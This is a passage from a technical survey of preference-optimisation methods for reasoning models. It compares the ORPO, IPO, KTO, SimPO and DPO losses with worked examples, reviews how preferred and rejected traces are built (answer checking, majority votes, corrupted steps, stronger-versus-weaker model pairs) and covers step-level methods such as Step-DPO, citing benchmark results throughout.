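Even this second description is loose, because odds of 4 describe a typical token rather than the whole response. Hong and colleagues interpret them as meaning that the model is four times as likely to generate the response as not, but if the response has 1,000 tokens with a mean token probability of 0.8, the probability of generating it is about 10⁻⁹⁷.

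Using odds instead of probabilities makes a difference here only because of length normalisation. Without it, the odds would be P/(1 − P) with P around 10⁻⁹⁷, so 1 − P would be indistinguishable from 1 and the log-odds would effectively be the log-probability. The loss would then compare two summed log-probabilities, and it would saturate. If both responses have 1,000 tokens, the difference is 1,000 × log(0.8/0.7), or about 134, which gives a loss of about 10⁻⁵⁸ and practically no gradient. With the two probabilities swapped, the loss would be about 134 and would dominate the batch.

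After normalisation, using odds rather than probabilities makes a difference. The log odds ratio of 0.539 is the sum of 0.134 from the ratio of the two probabilities and 0.405 from the ratio of their complements, 0.3/0.2. The odds also multiply each response's gradient by 1/(1 − p), which is 5 at p = 0.8 and 20 at p = 0.95. This factor is largest for text to which the model already assigns a very high probability, including most of a reasoning trace it generated itself. Hong and colleagues incorrectly describe the factor as amplifying the gradient when the probability is low.

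*RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024) shows that when the two probabilities are close, ORPO's comparison term is nearly the same as a length-normalised DPO loss with no reference model and β = 1/(1 − p(y_l)). In the example, this approximation gives a margin of 0.445 instead of 0.539. The odds ratio therefore works much like a β that varies from pair to pair.

### IPO: a target for the gap

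A verifier's preferences are more extreme than a person's because a right trace beats a wrong one every time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a win probability of 1 requires an infinite difference in reward. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that DPO's solution then gives the losing response zero probability whatever the value of β, so the penalty for moving away from the reference model stops working. Human labels can cause the same problem. If 80% of people would prefer one response but the dataset records only one vote, the observed preference for that response is usually 100%.

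They trace this to the log-odds. Raising a win probability from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 2.2 to the log-odds, and raising one from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.3, so DPO's underlying objective values the second improvement slightly more. Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), uses the win probability itself, which can't exceed 1. The resulting loss is a squared error:

L_IPO = (u_w − u_l − 1/(2τ))²

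The parameter τ takes the place of β. With τ = 0.1, the target gap is 5, so the pair with log-ratios of +2 and −3 has zero loss and contributes no gradient. If the gap grows to 8, the loss pushes it back towards 5.

With the three pairs from the pens problem, A–C, B–C and D–C, DPO drives the probability of C towards zero but does not determine how the remaining probability is split among A, B and D. IPO has a unique solution among these four traces. C ends with probability 0.0036, and A, B and D end with 0.613, 0.230 and 0.153, which keeps their original proportions. In this respect IPO behaves like rejection sampling, except that it leaves the wrong trace a small probability.

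IPO still constrains only the gap between the two log-ratios. The log-ratios of −5 and −10 also give it a loss of zero, and the loss doesn't constrain the probability of responses outside the pairs. Nor does IPO guarantee that the model will rank the preferred response higher. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) rewrites the target as the reference model's log-ratio between the two responses plus a constant, so if the reference model favours the rejected response strongly enough, the trained model will still favour it at zero loss. The constant is also the same for every pair, which, according to *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025), amplifies the signal from pairs whose true difference is small and dampens it for pairs whose difference is large.

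The theory behind IPO is persuasive, but the experiments are limited. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested it on problems with three or four possible actions, without a language model. Meng and colleagues compared the losses on chat models, tuning the settings for each. IPO did worse than DPO in all four setups on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 questions whose answers are judged by a language model. Zhao and colleagues also found DPO better after a separate parameter search. Stopping DPO early probably provides much of the benefit intended by IPO's target.

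### KTO: labels without pairs

A verifier marks traces one at a time, and building pairs from the marks wastes some of them. If a model fails all 20 attempts at a problem, there is no preferred trace and DPO has nothing to train on. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) needs only a label of good or bad on each response. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, took its form from prospect theory, the psychologists' account of how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point. The loss is

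good response: λ_D [1 − σ(β(u − z₀))]

bad response: λ_U [1 − σ(β(z₀ − u))]

The reference point z₀ is an estimate of how far the whole policy has moved from the reference model. To save compute, developers match each prompt in a batch with a response to a different prompt, average the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, and replace a negative average with zero. If training raises the probability of a good response only by raising the probability of responses in general, z₀ rises too and the loss doesn't improve.

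KTO can distinguish the two outcomes that DPO can't. With β = 0.1, both weights at 1 and z₀ at zero, log-ratios of +2 for the good response and −3 for the bad one give losses of 0.450 and 0.426, which sum to 0.876. Log-ratios of −5 and −10 give 0.622 and 0.269, which sum to 0.891. The totals are close, but in the second case the good response has the larger loss and is pushed up more strongly than the bad response is pushed down.

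The weights λ_D and λ_U compensate for unequal numbers of good and bad examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing them so that the good examples carry between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the bad ones. With one right trace for every 19 wrong ones, that means setting λ_U to 1 and λ_D between 19 and 28.5. In one test with a seven-billion-parameter Llama model, KTO still outperformed DPO after they discarded 90% of the good examples. *MR-Align* (2025), which applies KTO to reasoning models to improve their factual accuracy, cites this tolerance of imbalance.

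KTO's loss curve also flattens at both ends. DPO gives the greatest weight to pairs that the model gets badly wrong, whereas KTO's gradient fades for any response whose log-ratio is far from z₀ in either direction. This protects training from mislabelled examples, but KTO may also ignore a correct trace that is very hard for the model to learn, a limitation acknowledged in the KTO paper. The second effect is the greater concern for mathematics with a reliable answer check, because fewer labels are wrong.

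The curve seems to matter a lot on noisier data. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback, a set of general chat preferences, and measured its accuracy on GSM8K. SFT alone scored 39.0%, ORPO 36.5%, DPO 40.0% and KTO 53.5%. Replacing KTO's curve with a logarithmic one like DPO's cut its score to 42.5%, and removing the reference model cut it to 47.5%. None of the training data came from a verifier, so this is evidence about how well chat training preserves or improves arithmetic. On AlpacaEval 2, Meng and colleagues found that KTO scored below DPO in all four setups, and neither result establishes a general ranking.

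### SimPO: averages in place of a reference model

Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) drops the reference model and uses the average log-probability per token as the reward:

L_SimPO = −log σ((β/n_w) log π(y_w) − (β/n_l) log π(y_l) − γ)

Here n_w and n_l are the lengths of the two responses, and γ is the margin by which the preferred response's reward should exceed the rejected response's. Meng and colleagues recommend β between 2 and 2.5 and γ between 0.5 and 1.5. With β = 2, γ = 0.5 and the mean token probabilities from the ORPO example, the reward difference is 2 × log(0.8/0.7) = 0.267. Subtracting γ gives −0.233, and the loss is 0.816. The model already ranks the pair correctly, but the loss is higher than the 0.693 for a DPO pair before training because the reward difference is smaller than γ.

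Averaging log-probabilities over tokens matters most in SimPO's results. On Mistral's seven-billion-parameter base model, SimPO had a length-corrected win rate of 21.5% on AlpacaEval 2, against 15.1% for DPO. Setting γ to zero lowered SimPO's score to 16.8%, while removing length normalisation lowered it to 11.9% and made the model produce long, repetitive text. Length normalisation helps because a sum of log-probabilities gets more negative with every token. When the preferred response is the longer one, a loss on raw sums has to inflate the probabilities of long text to rank that response higher. DPO avoids part of this problem because the reference model's log-probability also falls with length, and the log-ratio subtracts it.

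The margin γ may substitute for the missing reference model. Zhao and colleagues found that adding a margin to DPO steadily lowered its score. They argue that γ stands in for a reference model that gives every pair the same gap, whereas a real one gives each pair a different gap.

SimPO's loss has no reference model, so nothing in it keeps the policy near its starting point. Meng and colleagues rely on a small learning rate and varied data to limit drift. They measured only modest drift, but acknowledge that the model could reach a low loss while its text gets worse. *MDPO* (2025) still builds its method for mathematical reasoning on SimPO.

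### Which choices matter for long traces

| Loss | What it compares | Shape | Pairs | Reference model | Averages over tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | log-ratios of the two responses | logistic | yes | yes | no |
| IPO | log-ratios of the two responses | squared, with a target | yes | yes | no |
| KTO | each log-ratio with a shared baseline | flat at both ends | no | yes | no |
| ORPO | odds of each response, plus SFT | logistic | yes | no | yes |
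| SimPO | mean log-probabilities | logistic, with a margin | yes | no | yes |

For traces of thousands of tokens, the last column probably matters most. DPO sums the changes in token log-probability over the whole response. If training makes each token of a 5,000-token rejected trace just 1% less likely and leaves the preferred trace unchanged, the rejected trace's log-ratio is about −50, and with β = 0.1 the margin is 5. The gradient's weight falls to 0.007, so the pair has little further effect on training. Yet the wrong step may be almost as likely as before, because the margin came mostly from small changes in the probabilities of other tokens. IPO's target log-ratio difference of 5 requires a change of only 0.1% per token.

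Averaging log-probabilities over tokens creates the opposite problem. With β = 2 and γ = 0.5, SimPO's margin requires a mean difference of 0.25 per token, which adds up to 1,250 for two traces of 5,000 tokens. A change at a single decisive step could not produce a difference that large. A developer who switches between sums and averages has to choose β again, because the same value has an effect thousands of times stronger or weaker. Neither summing nor averaging gives the tokens in a faulty step more weight than the tokens around them.

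Averaging also affects openings that the two traces share. In DPO, the preferred and rejected gradients on these shared tokens cancel. With averaging, each trace's gradient is divided by its length, so they cancel only if the traces are equally long. If the preferred trace has 2,000 tokens and the rejected one 8,000, each shared token gets an upward push proportional to 1/2,000 and a downward push proportional to 1/8,000, so the opening becomes more likely. If the preferred trace is longer, the opening becomes less likely, even though it led to the right answer. Traces from reasoning models vary greatly in length, so this could affect many pairs.

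The next most important choice is whether anything in the loss keeps the preferred trace's own probability from falling. ORPO does this with its SFT term, DPO can do it with an added NLL term, and KTO raises the probability of each good response separately. Plain DPO, IPO and SimPO constrain only the difference between the preferred and rejected responses' scores, so the preferred trace can become less likely as long as the rejected one falls further. A long trace has thousands of tokens at which its probability can drop.

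The extra compute and memory that a reference model needs are a lesser concern. ORPO needs two forward passes per pair, one for each response, while DPO needs four. But Meng and colleagues cut running time by only about 20% and peak memory by about 10% when they dropped the reference model. Both the traces and the reference model stay fixed during ordinary DPO training, so developers can also compute the reference log-probabilities once and store them.

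The preference pairs may matter more than any of these choices. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, trained Llama-3.1-8B with several losses on summaries of Reddit posts and tested it on news articles. With preferences from Reddit alone, DPO, KTO and ORPO won between 35% and 51% of comparisons with the reference summaries. When a larger model supplied the preferred summaries for news articles, the same three losses won between 79% and 83%. The change of data raised the win rate for every loss by at least 30 points, while the difference between losses on the new data was less than five points. However, summaries are far shorter than reasoning traces.

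## Where do preferred and rejected traces come from, and how much do they help?

Developers can decide which of two traces to prefer by checking both final answers, by counting how often the model reaches each answer, by damaging a good solution on purpose, or by assuming that a large model writes better traces than a small one. The last method is the crudest, but some of the strongest fully open reasoning models now train on pairs made this way.

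### Checking the final answer

Pang and colleagues labelled traces for about 7,500 GSM8K training problems by checking their answers. In each of four rounds, they sampled 30 traces per problem, sorted them into right and wrong, and added the dataset's human-written solution to the right group. They then formed ten pairs per problem by repeatedly taking the next trace from each group, returning to the start of a group when it ran out. The reference model was the model from the start of the round.

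Each round gave 55,000 to 60,000 pairs. The loss on a pair adds the preferred trace's NLL, averaged over its n_w tokens, to the DPO loss:

L = L_DPO − (α/n_w) log π(y_w)

They set α to 1 and β to 0.1. On the pens problem, 30 samples would include about 20 right traces and 10 wrong ones. All the rejected traces would be copies of C, and one or two of the ten preferred traces would probably be D, the lucky subtraction. If all 30 samples were wrong, the human solution would be the preferred trace in all ten pairs, so the problem would still contribute to training, whereas rejection sampling would discard it.

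They ran the same experiment on MATH and on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. All the models in this table started from Llama-2-70B-Chat, and the figures are percentages of test problems solved:

| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| SFT on the preferred traces | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| SFT on the preferred traces, then DPO | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
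| DPO with NLL term, round 1 | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |
| round 2 | 78.0 | 86.2 | 19.9 |
| round 3 | 81.1 | 86.7 | 20.8 |
| round 4 | 81.6 | – | – |

Round 1 beat SFT on the preferred traces by 7.9 points on GSM8K and 5.0 on ARC-Challenge, but by only 0.9 on MATH, which is the gain from adding the rejected traces. It beat plain DPO by 11.3, 2.0 and 5.3 points on the same benchmarks, which is the gain from the NLL term. Running SFT first doesn't replace the NLL term, since SFT followed by DPO did worse than DPO alone on GSM8K and MATH. The term apparently has to be applied while the model is learning from the pairs. Without it, the preferred traces became less probable during training on GSM8K, which a later section explains.

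The rejected traces seem to help by correcting the side effect of SFT that Hong and colleagues found in dialogue data. When Pang and colleagues ran SFT on the preferred traces, the rejected ones became almost as likely as the preferred ones. It is less clear why the rejected traces added so little on MATH. The model solved only one MATH problem in eight, so many of its wrong traces may have gone wrong early, in ways that taught it little about how to finish a solution.

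The gains on GSM8K shrank from 17.5 points in the first round to 4.9, 3.1 and 0.5 in the next three. Each round also removed a smaller share of the remaining errors (39%, 18%, 14% and 3%), so having fewer mistakes left to fix doesn't fully explain the decline.

One cause is that the set of problems never changed. A problem yields a pair only if at least one sample is wrong. All 30 samples are right 4% of the time at a pass rate of 90%, but 74% of the time at a pass rate of 99%. On ARC-Challenge, the number of pairs fell from about 20,000 to 11,000 and then to 5,000. For the last two GSM8K rounds, Pang and colleagues raised the sampling temperature from 0.8 to 1.3, hoping to get enough wrong traces. Some of the extra errors were probably ones the model would rarely make at a normal temperature.

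Traces from the improved model helped more than extra traces from the original model. Doubling the number of pairs in the first round raised GSM8K accuracy from 73.1% to 74.8%, while a second round with new pairs raised it to 78.0%.

Part of the first round's gain may come from the model giving its most common answer more reliably. Before training, a majority vote over 32 samples scored 70.7%, close to the 73.1% the model reached with a single answer after one round. But majority voting reached 88.7% after four rounds, so training did more than make the model consistent.

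### Letting the model vote

In *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024) trained without known answers by treating the model's most common answer to each problem as correct. This relies on correct solutions agreeing while wrong ones spread over many answers. They sampled eight traces per problem, then used one with the most common answer as the preferred trace and one with the least common answer as the rejected trace. They dropped problems where fewer than half the traces gave the most common answer. They also sampled eight more traces per problem at a higher temperature to find rejected ones.

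The loss is the same DPO and NLL combination, multiplied by a weight for each pair:

w = (votes for the preferred answer − votes for the rejected answer) / 8

If five traces on the pens problem give 8 as the answer and three give 6, the weight is 0.25. If the split is seven to one, the weight is 0.75. Because nobody has to supply answers, a model can also write new training problems, and the vote filters out problems where no answer has a clear lead.

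After two rounds of training, the pre-trained Llama-3 8B model's accuracy rose from 41.2% to 63.9% on GSM8K and from 14.5% to 19.7% on MATH. The same kind of training with known answers instead of votes reached 64.3% and 20.3%. SFT on the majority answers reached only 56.7% and 17.0%, so the rejected traces helped here too. Some of the improvement over the starting model probably comes from practice at answering in the required format, but that doesn't affect the comparison between votes and known answers.

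When the majority is wrong, training on the pair can teach the model the mistake. If only the first eight traces on the pens problem are counted, the vote produces a correct pair 67% of the time and a reversed one 11% of the time. Otherwise the vote is tied or unanimous and there is no pair. Reversed pairs make up 14% of all pairs but carry only 10% of the total weight, because wrong answers usually win by fewer votes than correct ones. In the experiments, weighting the pairs raised first-round accuracy on GSM8K from 58.5% to 61.0%.

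Sampling more votes would remove most of these accidents, but it can't help when the model's most likely answer is wrong. If the model chose addition 80% of the time after "4 groups", the answer 6 would have probability 0.6, and more votes would make the reversed label more likely.

Prasad and colleagues checked their MATH pairs against the known answers. With the threshold at half the votes, the preferred traces were right 57 percentage points more often than the rejected ones. If the two answers in a pair always differ, the preferred answer was wrong in between 22% and 43% of the pairs. The model still improved to 17.4% in the first round. Lowering the threshold to 10% of the votes gave 6,700 pairs, but the difference in accuracy fell to 18 points and the trained model scored 15.4%. Raising it to 70% gave cleaner pairs but fewer than 700 of them, and the model scored 14.8%. Training therefore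 works even with many wrong labels, as long as the right ones clearly outnumber them.

The vote is less useful on hard problems. In the first round, only about 600 of the original MATH training problems yielded a usable pair, against about 2,700 when the answers were known. The model's sampled answers also agreed more with each other after each round. In the second round, single-answer accuracy kept rising, while the accuracy of an eight-way vote fell from 71.5% to 71.1% on GSM8K and from 25.7% to 24.6% on MATH. By then, training was mostly moving the model's single answers towards the majority answer, and it would do the same when the majority was wrong.

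### Damaging good solutions

Another way to get a rejected trace is to corrupt a correct solution. In *PORT*, Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid (2025) split GSM8K's human-written solutions into about 34,000 steps and replaced every digit in a step with a random one. In the pens problem, "4 × 2 = 8" might become "7 × 3 = 1". Each pair consists of the correct next step and its corrupted version, both following the same earlier steps.

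Falcon2-11B scored 54.7% on GSM8K before training, 55.4% after SFT on the steps, and 58.9% after DPO on pairs of original and damaged steps. Using three damaged versions of each step raised the DPO score to 59.3%. Mistral-7B rose from 38.5% to 39.1% with SFT and to 42.7% with DPO. The gains are modest, but they require almost nothing beyond the training run once the solutions exist.

Taking the rejected steps from a weaker model worked less well. Falcon2-11B scored 56.1% with steps from Llama-7B. With steps from Gemma-2B, it scored 53.7%, lower than before training, and tripling the number of Gemma steps lowered the score to 51.4%. Occasional valid steps from the weaker models can't explain the failure, because Lahlou and colleagues scrambled the digits in their steps as well. The cause may be the wording. A human step with scrambled digits differs from the original only in its numbers, so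 the model can reduce the loss only by learning something about the numbers. A step written by Gemma also differs in phrasing and length, so the model can reduce the loss by learning to sound less like Gemma.

Random digits are still a poor imitation of real mistakes. Trace C adds where it should multiply, but its sum, 4 + 2 = 6, is correct. Replacing digits never produces that kind of error, whereas sampling from the model being trained produces the errors that model tends to make. This is probably one reason Pang and colleagues gained 7.9 points over SFT and Lahlou and colleagues only 3.5, although the models and training data also differed.

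In another comparison of the losses from the previous section, using the same damaged steps, DPO scored highest at 58.9%, followed by IPO at 56.4%, ORPO at 55.4% and KTO at 54.6%. But KTO had a large lead on GSM8K when Ethayarajh and colleagues trained on general chat preferences.

### Pairing a stronger model with a weaker one

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a model can learn from the difference in quality between a preferred and a rejected response, even when it could already write something better than either.

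Their simplest test counted bold section headings instead of measuring reasoning. Llama-3.2-3B's responses contained 5.9 headings on average. SFT on responses with three headings reduced the average to 4.4, as expected from imitation. DPO that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the labels reduced the average to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged at 6.1. The model learned from the pairs whether to use more or fewer headings, but not to stop at three.

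The Tülu 3 developers built their preference data by collecting responses from many models, some with 70 billion parameters or more, and paying roughly $10,000 for GPT-4o to score them. In their main experiment, Geng and colleagues kept Tülu 3's prompts and eight-billion-parameter SFT model. For every prompt, they labelled a response from Qwen2.5-3B as preferred and one from Qwen2.5-1.5B as rejected, without using a judge. Training on these pairs raised the average over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original preference data. GPT-4o's labels matched the size-based labels on 80.5% of pairs, and training on GPT-4o's labels instead gave 62.9.

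The rise on MATH from 31.2% to 42.6% could be ordinary learning from a better teacher rather than from weaker models, since Qwen2.5-3B scores 63.1% there, twice the SFT model's original score. GSM8K gives a cleaner test with a smaller pair, because Qwen2.5-1.5B scores 66.2% and Qwen2.5-0.5B 39.2%, both well below the SFT model's 76.0%. Training the SFT model to prefer the 1.5B model's solutions to the 0.5B model's still raised its score to 79.8%. This is decent evidence that two inferior sets of solutions can improve a model's reasoning, although the gain is small.

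A larger quality difference between preferred and rejected responses helps up to a point. Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets, one for every pair among seven Qwen2.5 models, and had GPT-4o rate the responses from 1 to 5. Results improved as the difference grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Once the preferred responses were about as good as the student's own, making them better added little. Two datasets made the student worse. Both paired preferred responses from the 72-billion-parameter model with rejected responses from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model, all of them much better than the student's. During training, the student became less likely to produce either kind of response, and Geng and colleagues suspect that it was learning to avoid good behaviour.

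They also prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple classifier. Here a model is a direction in space, and its accuracy depends only on the cosine, α, of its angle to the true direction:

accuracy = 1 − arccos(α)/π

Training on the pairs moves the student along the preferred teacher's direction minus the rejected teacher's. When both directions are scaled to length one, the component of this difference along the correct direction is α_c − α_r, which is positive whenever the preferred teacher is more accurate. The rest of the difference comes from the teachers' errors. In a high-dimensional space, these errors are almost always nearly perpendicular to the student's own, so they do little harm at first.

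Suppose the cosines are 0.8 for the student and 0.5 and 0.3 for the teachers, giving accuracies of 79.5%, 66.7% and 59.7%. If the teachers' errors have nothing in common, the best possible step improves the student by only about 0.1 points, and a step more than twice as long makes it worse. If both teachers err in the same direction, most of the error cancels in the subtraction and the student can reach 88.5%. This suggests a reason to take both responses from one model family, as Geng and colleagues did, because related models probably share many mistakes. The harm from too long a step also fits the report by Ettinger and colleagues in *Olmo 3* that stopping early is important for good preference tuning.

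### Olmo 3 Think

Ettinger and colleagues applied this idea to long reasoning traces. For each of 200,000 prompts, they used a trace from Qwen3-32B as the preferred response and one from Qwen3-0.6B as the rejected response, without checking which answers were right. They filtered the preferred traces by topic and for mentions of other models' identities, but didn't filter the rejected traces because a faulty one might give a useful contrast. Fewer than 20,000 of the prompts came from mathematics datasets.

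On a development version of the seven-billion-parameter model, further SFT on the preferred traces reduced the average over ten benchmarks from 70.3 to 64.5, and all ten scores fell. DPO on the pairs instead raised the average to 72.9. The developers suggest that the preferred traces were weaker than the data already used for the model's SFT.

It is strange that the student got worse by imitating Qwen3-32B, a much better model that averages 83.2 on those benchmarks. The earlier SFT traces came largely from other models, so a change of style may have contributed. Olmo 3 shows that preference training can use a stronger model's traces to improve a model when imitation no longer does, rather than that a model can learn from two weaker ones.

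The next table gives the released models' scores after each training stage. ZebraLogic is a set of logic-grid puzzles, LiveCodeBench tests programming, and IFEval checks whether a response follows precise instructions, such as a word limit.

| Benchmark | 7B: SFT | 7B: DPO | 7B: RLVR | 32B: SFT | 32B: DPO | 32B: RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 69.6 | 74.6 | 71.6 | 73.5 | 76.0 | 76.8 |
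| AIME 2025 | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 |
| MATH | 94.4 | 92.4 | 95.1 | 95.6 | 95.9 | 96.1 |
| ZebraLogic | 57.9 | 60.6 | 66.5 | 70.5 | 74.5 | 76.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.2 | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 |
| IFEval | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 |

DPO produced most of the improvement in programming and a large part of the improvement on AIME 2025. It made instruction following slightly worse, and reinforcement learning produced all of the improvement there. A longer reinforcement learning run later raised the larger model's scores to 78.1% on AIME 2025 and 93.8% on IFEval, so how much each stage contributes depends partly on how long each one runs.

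The developers also tried skipping DPO. Over 1,000 steps, reinforcement learning raised the seven-billion-parameter model's average from 70.1 to 71.9 when it started from SFT, and from 72.7 to 74.1 when it started from DPO. The gain was larger without DPO (1.8 points versus 1.4), although the developers describe it as larger after DPO. The model with the DPO stage still finished higher, but this comparison rests on one run for each starting point.

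The effect of starting reinforcement learning from the DPO model instead of the SFT model varied by benchmark. On OMEGA, a set of mathematics problems that reinforcement learning targeted directly, both models reached about the same score. On AIME 2025, the SFT model came close to catching up. On AlpacaEval, where reinforcement learning helped little, the DPO model kept its lead. The DPO model also had a higher pass@k than the SFT model on AIME for up to 32 attempts, so DPO did more than make the model repeat solutions it could already find.

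### The same pairs in a mixture-of-experts model

Training on good pairs can still make a model worse. Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, trained a fully open model on 150,000 of the Olmo 3 pairs. The loss went down as expected, but the model's benchmark accuracy fell below that of the SFT checkpoint. The same recipe caused no such problem in a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token.

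Instella-MoE is a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, of which about 2.8 billion are active for any one token. In most layers, a router sends each token to six of 64 small networks called experts. Developers usually add a load-balancing mechanism to prevent a few experts from receiving all the tokens. Instella-MoE mainly used a bias on each expert's score, which moved by a set amount between training steps, along with a small extra loss.

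Liu and colleagues had set up this load-balancing mechanism for earlier stages with much higher learning rates. The peak learning rate in DPO was 1,250 times lower than in SFT, so the model's weights changed very little at each step while the biases could keep moving as fast as before. Compared with the SFT model, the top-ranked expert changed for 54% of tokens with load balancing on and 5% with it off. DPO began to help once load balancing was off, and the average over 12 benchmarks rose from 71.6 after SFT to 72.7 after DPO. A final stage of reinforcement learning and distillation brought it to 73.2. Liu and colleagues give no scores for the failed run with load balancing on, so it is hard to judge how much damage the rerouting did.

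DPO improved Instella-MoE from 48.7% to 53.4% on LiveCodeBench and from 71.4% to 73.2% on AIME 2025. But its score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, fell from 81.5% to 77.1%, and both Olmo 3 models' scores also fell at this stage. The source models don't easily explain these drops, because the preferred traces came from Qwen3-32B, which scores 87.4% on IFEval, and the rejected traces came from Qwen3-0.6B, which scores only 62.3%.

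## Can the preference be placed on individual reasoning steps?

A preference pair made of whole traces can penalise correct steps. On the pens problem, when trace A is paired with trace C, their shared opening, "12 pens make 4 groups", cancels out of the DPO gradient. Trace B starts from the price of one pen, so when B is preferred over C, nothing cancels, and the update makes C's correct grouping step less likely along with the addition that follows it.

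Suppose the model has a separate adjustable score for each option at each choice and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax. The B–C update then lowers the score for grouping, the correct step, more than the score for adding, which falls by only 0.53 for every unit that the grouping score falls. The same update raises the log-probability of trace A, which also starts by grouping, about a tenth as much as an equally small update on A over C would.

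Developers can place the preference on individual reasoning steps by building pairs of solutions that differ only from a chosen step onwards. This has usually raised scores on mathematics benchmarks by a few points at most, and finding the right step can take a lot of extra sampling.

### What whole-trace DPO could learn in theory

In principle, DPO might work out for itself which step was at fault. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, show that the loss can be read token by token, with each token's log-ratio acting as a small reward of its own. For the ideal policy,

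β log(π*(token)/π_ref(token)) = r + V(after) − V(before)

The reward r is zero until the response ends. The value V of an unfinished response is β times the logarithm of the average of e^(reward/β) over the reference model's possible completions. After the last token, V is zero.

With β = 1, V is 0.75 at the start of the pens problem and 0.65 after "4 groups". Under the ideal policy, the opening therefore scores −0.10, multiplying scores 0.35 and adding scores −0.65. The totals are 0.25 for A and −0.75 for C, which match the log-ratios in the derivation of DPO. Most of C's negative total comes from the addition.

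Rafailov and colleagues prove that log-ratios of this kind can represent any token-level reward, up to differences that change neither the preferences nor the best policy. So in principle, DPO can judge parts of a response separately. But the loss on one pair depends only on each trace's total. Training only on the pair B over C could give C its −0.75 by making the opening less likely and leaving the chance of adding at 47%, and the loss would be the same. Pairs like A over C rule that out. Rafailov and colleagues also say that the training data determine how closely the learned credit matches the true reward.

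The paper supports its claim that DPO finds the right tokens with a demonstration. It trained Pythia 2.8B, a small language model, on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, then altered a correct summary by changing a job offer from $38,000 to $250,000 and an entry-level position to a management one. The token rewards fell at the false words and changed little elsewhere. This is encouraging, but spotting a wrong salary is much easier than finding the bad step in a long derivation.

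### Comparing only the next step

Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Step-DPO*, apply the ordinary DPO loss to one good and one bad next step, with the problem and the correct steps so far as the shared prompt. To make a pair, they sample a solution with numbered steps and keep it if the final answer is wrong. GPT-4 or a person finds the first incorrect step, which becomes the rejected step. The model then writes new continuations from just before that point, and the first step of one that reaches the right answer becomes the preferred step.

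In one of their examples, about remainders, the model gets three steps right and then computes −2505 + 12 × 210 as 30 rather than 15. The preferred step divides by 12 instead and gets the right remainder. On the pens problem, this procedure would turn C into a preference for multiplying over adding after "4 groups". The grouping step is in the prompt, so the loss never lowers its probability.

The annotation covers about 10,000 pairs. GPT-4 has to locate the errors, and may also have to remove preferred steps that are wrong despite leading to a right answer, but it doesn't have to write corrections. Its corrections worked less well than steps generated by the model being trained, perhaps because GPT-4's wording has low probability under that model and is hard to learn. A seven-billion-parameter Qwen2 model rose from 54.8% to 55.1% on MATH with GPT-4's corrections and to 55.8% with its own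 steps.

With 5,000 pairs each, whole-trace DPO brought the same model to 55.0% and Step-DPO brought it to 55.8%. A 72-billion-parameter model started at 61.7% and reached 62.5% with whole-trace DPO and 64.1% with Step-DPO.

Two later papers tested the method again. Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Step-DPO*, and *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) both started from the same seven-billion-parameter model and added a variant of their own. The MATH scores were:

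| Tested by | Before | Whole-trace DPO | Step-DPO | New variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and colleagues | 54.8 | 55.0 | 55.8 | – |
| Xu and colleagues | 53.9 | 20.0 | 54.9 | 55.4 |
| *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* | 53.9 | – | 55.3 | 55.6 |

Step-DPO raised scores each time, with average gains of 0.9 points on MATH and 0.3 on GSM8K across the seven models in the 2026 paper. A score near 55% on MATH's 5,000 test problems has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so any single gain is weak evidence, but the consistency of the gains suggests a small real effect.

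The collapse of whole-trace DPO to 20.0% is harder to interpret. Lai and colleagues saw no such collapse with the same starting model. They used β = 0.4 for Step-DPO at this size, while Xu and colleagues used 0.05 for their own method. If Xu and colleagues also used 0.05 for the DPO baseline, it could drift much further from the reference model. Because the baseline did so badly, comparing against it is a poor way to measure what step-level credit adds.

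Xu and colleagues object that Step-DPO ignores every step except one and needs expensive annotation to find it. They instead weight all the steps in both traces, using scores from a process reward model, a second model that rates individual steps. If step i has a score rᵢ between 0 and 1, its weight is

preferred trace: e^(γrᵢ) / Σ e^(γrⱼ)

rejected trace: e^(−γrᵢ) / Σ e^(−γrⱼ)

High-scoring steps in the preferred trace get a larger push up, and low-scoring steps in the rejected trace get a larger push down. The scorer is trained on 32 sampled solutions per problem, with every step labelled right or wrong according to its solution's final answer. The grouping step is labelled right in A and wrong in C, but with enough samples the scorer should learn the average, 0.53, which is the model's chance of success after that step. The sampling took 8.5 hours of A100 GPU time. Sampling extra continuations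 from every step took much more compute and changed accuracy by about a point.

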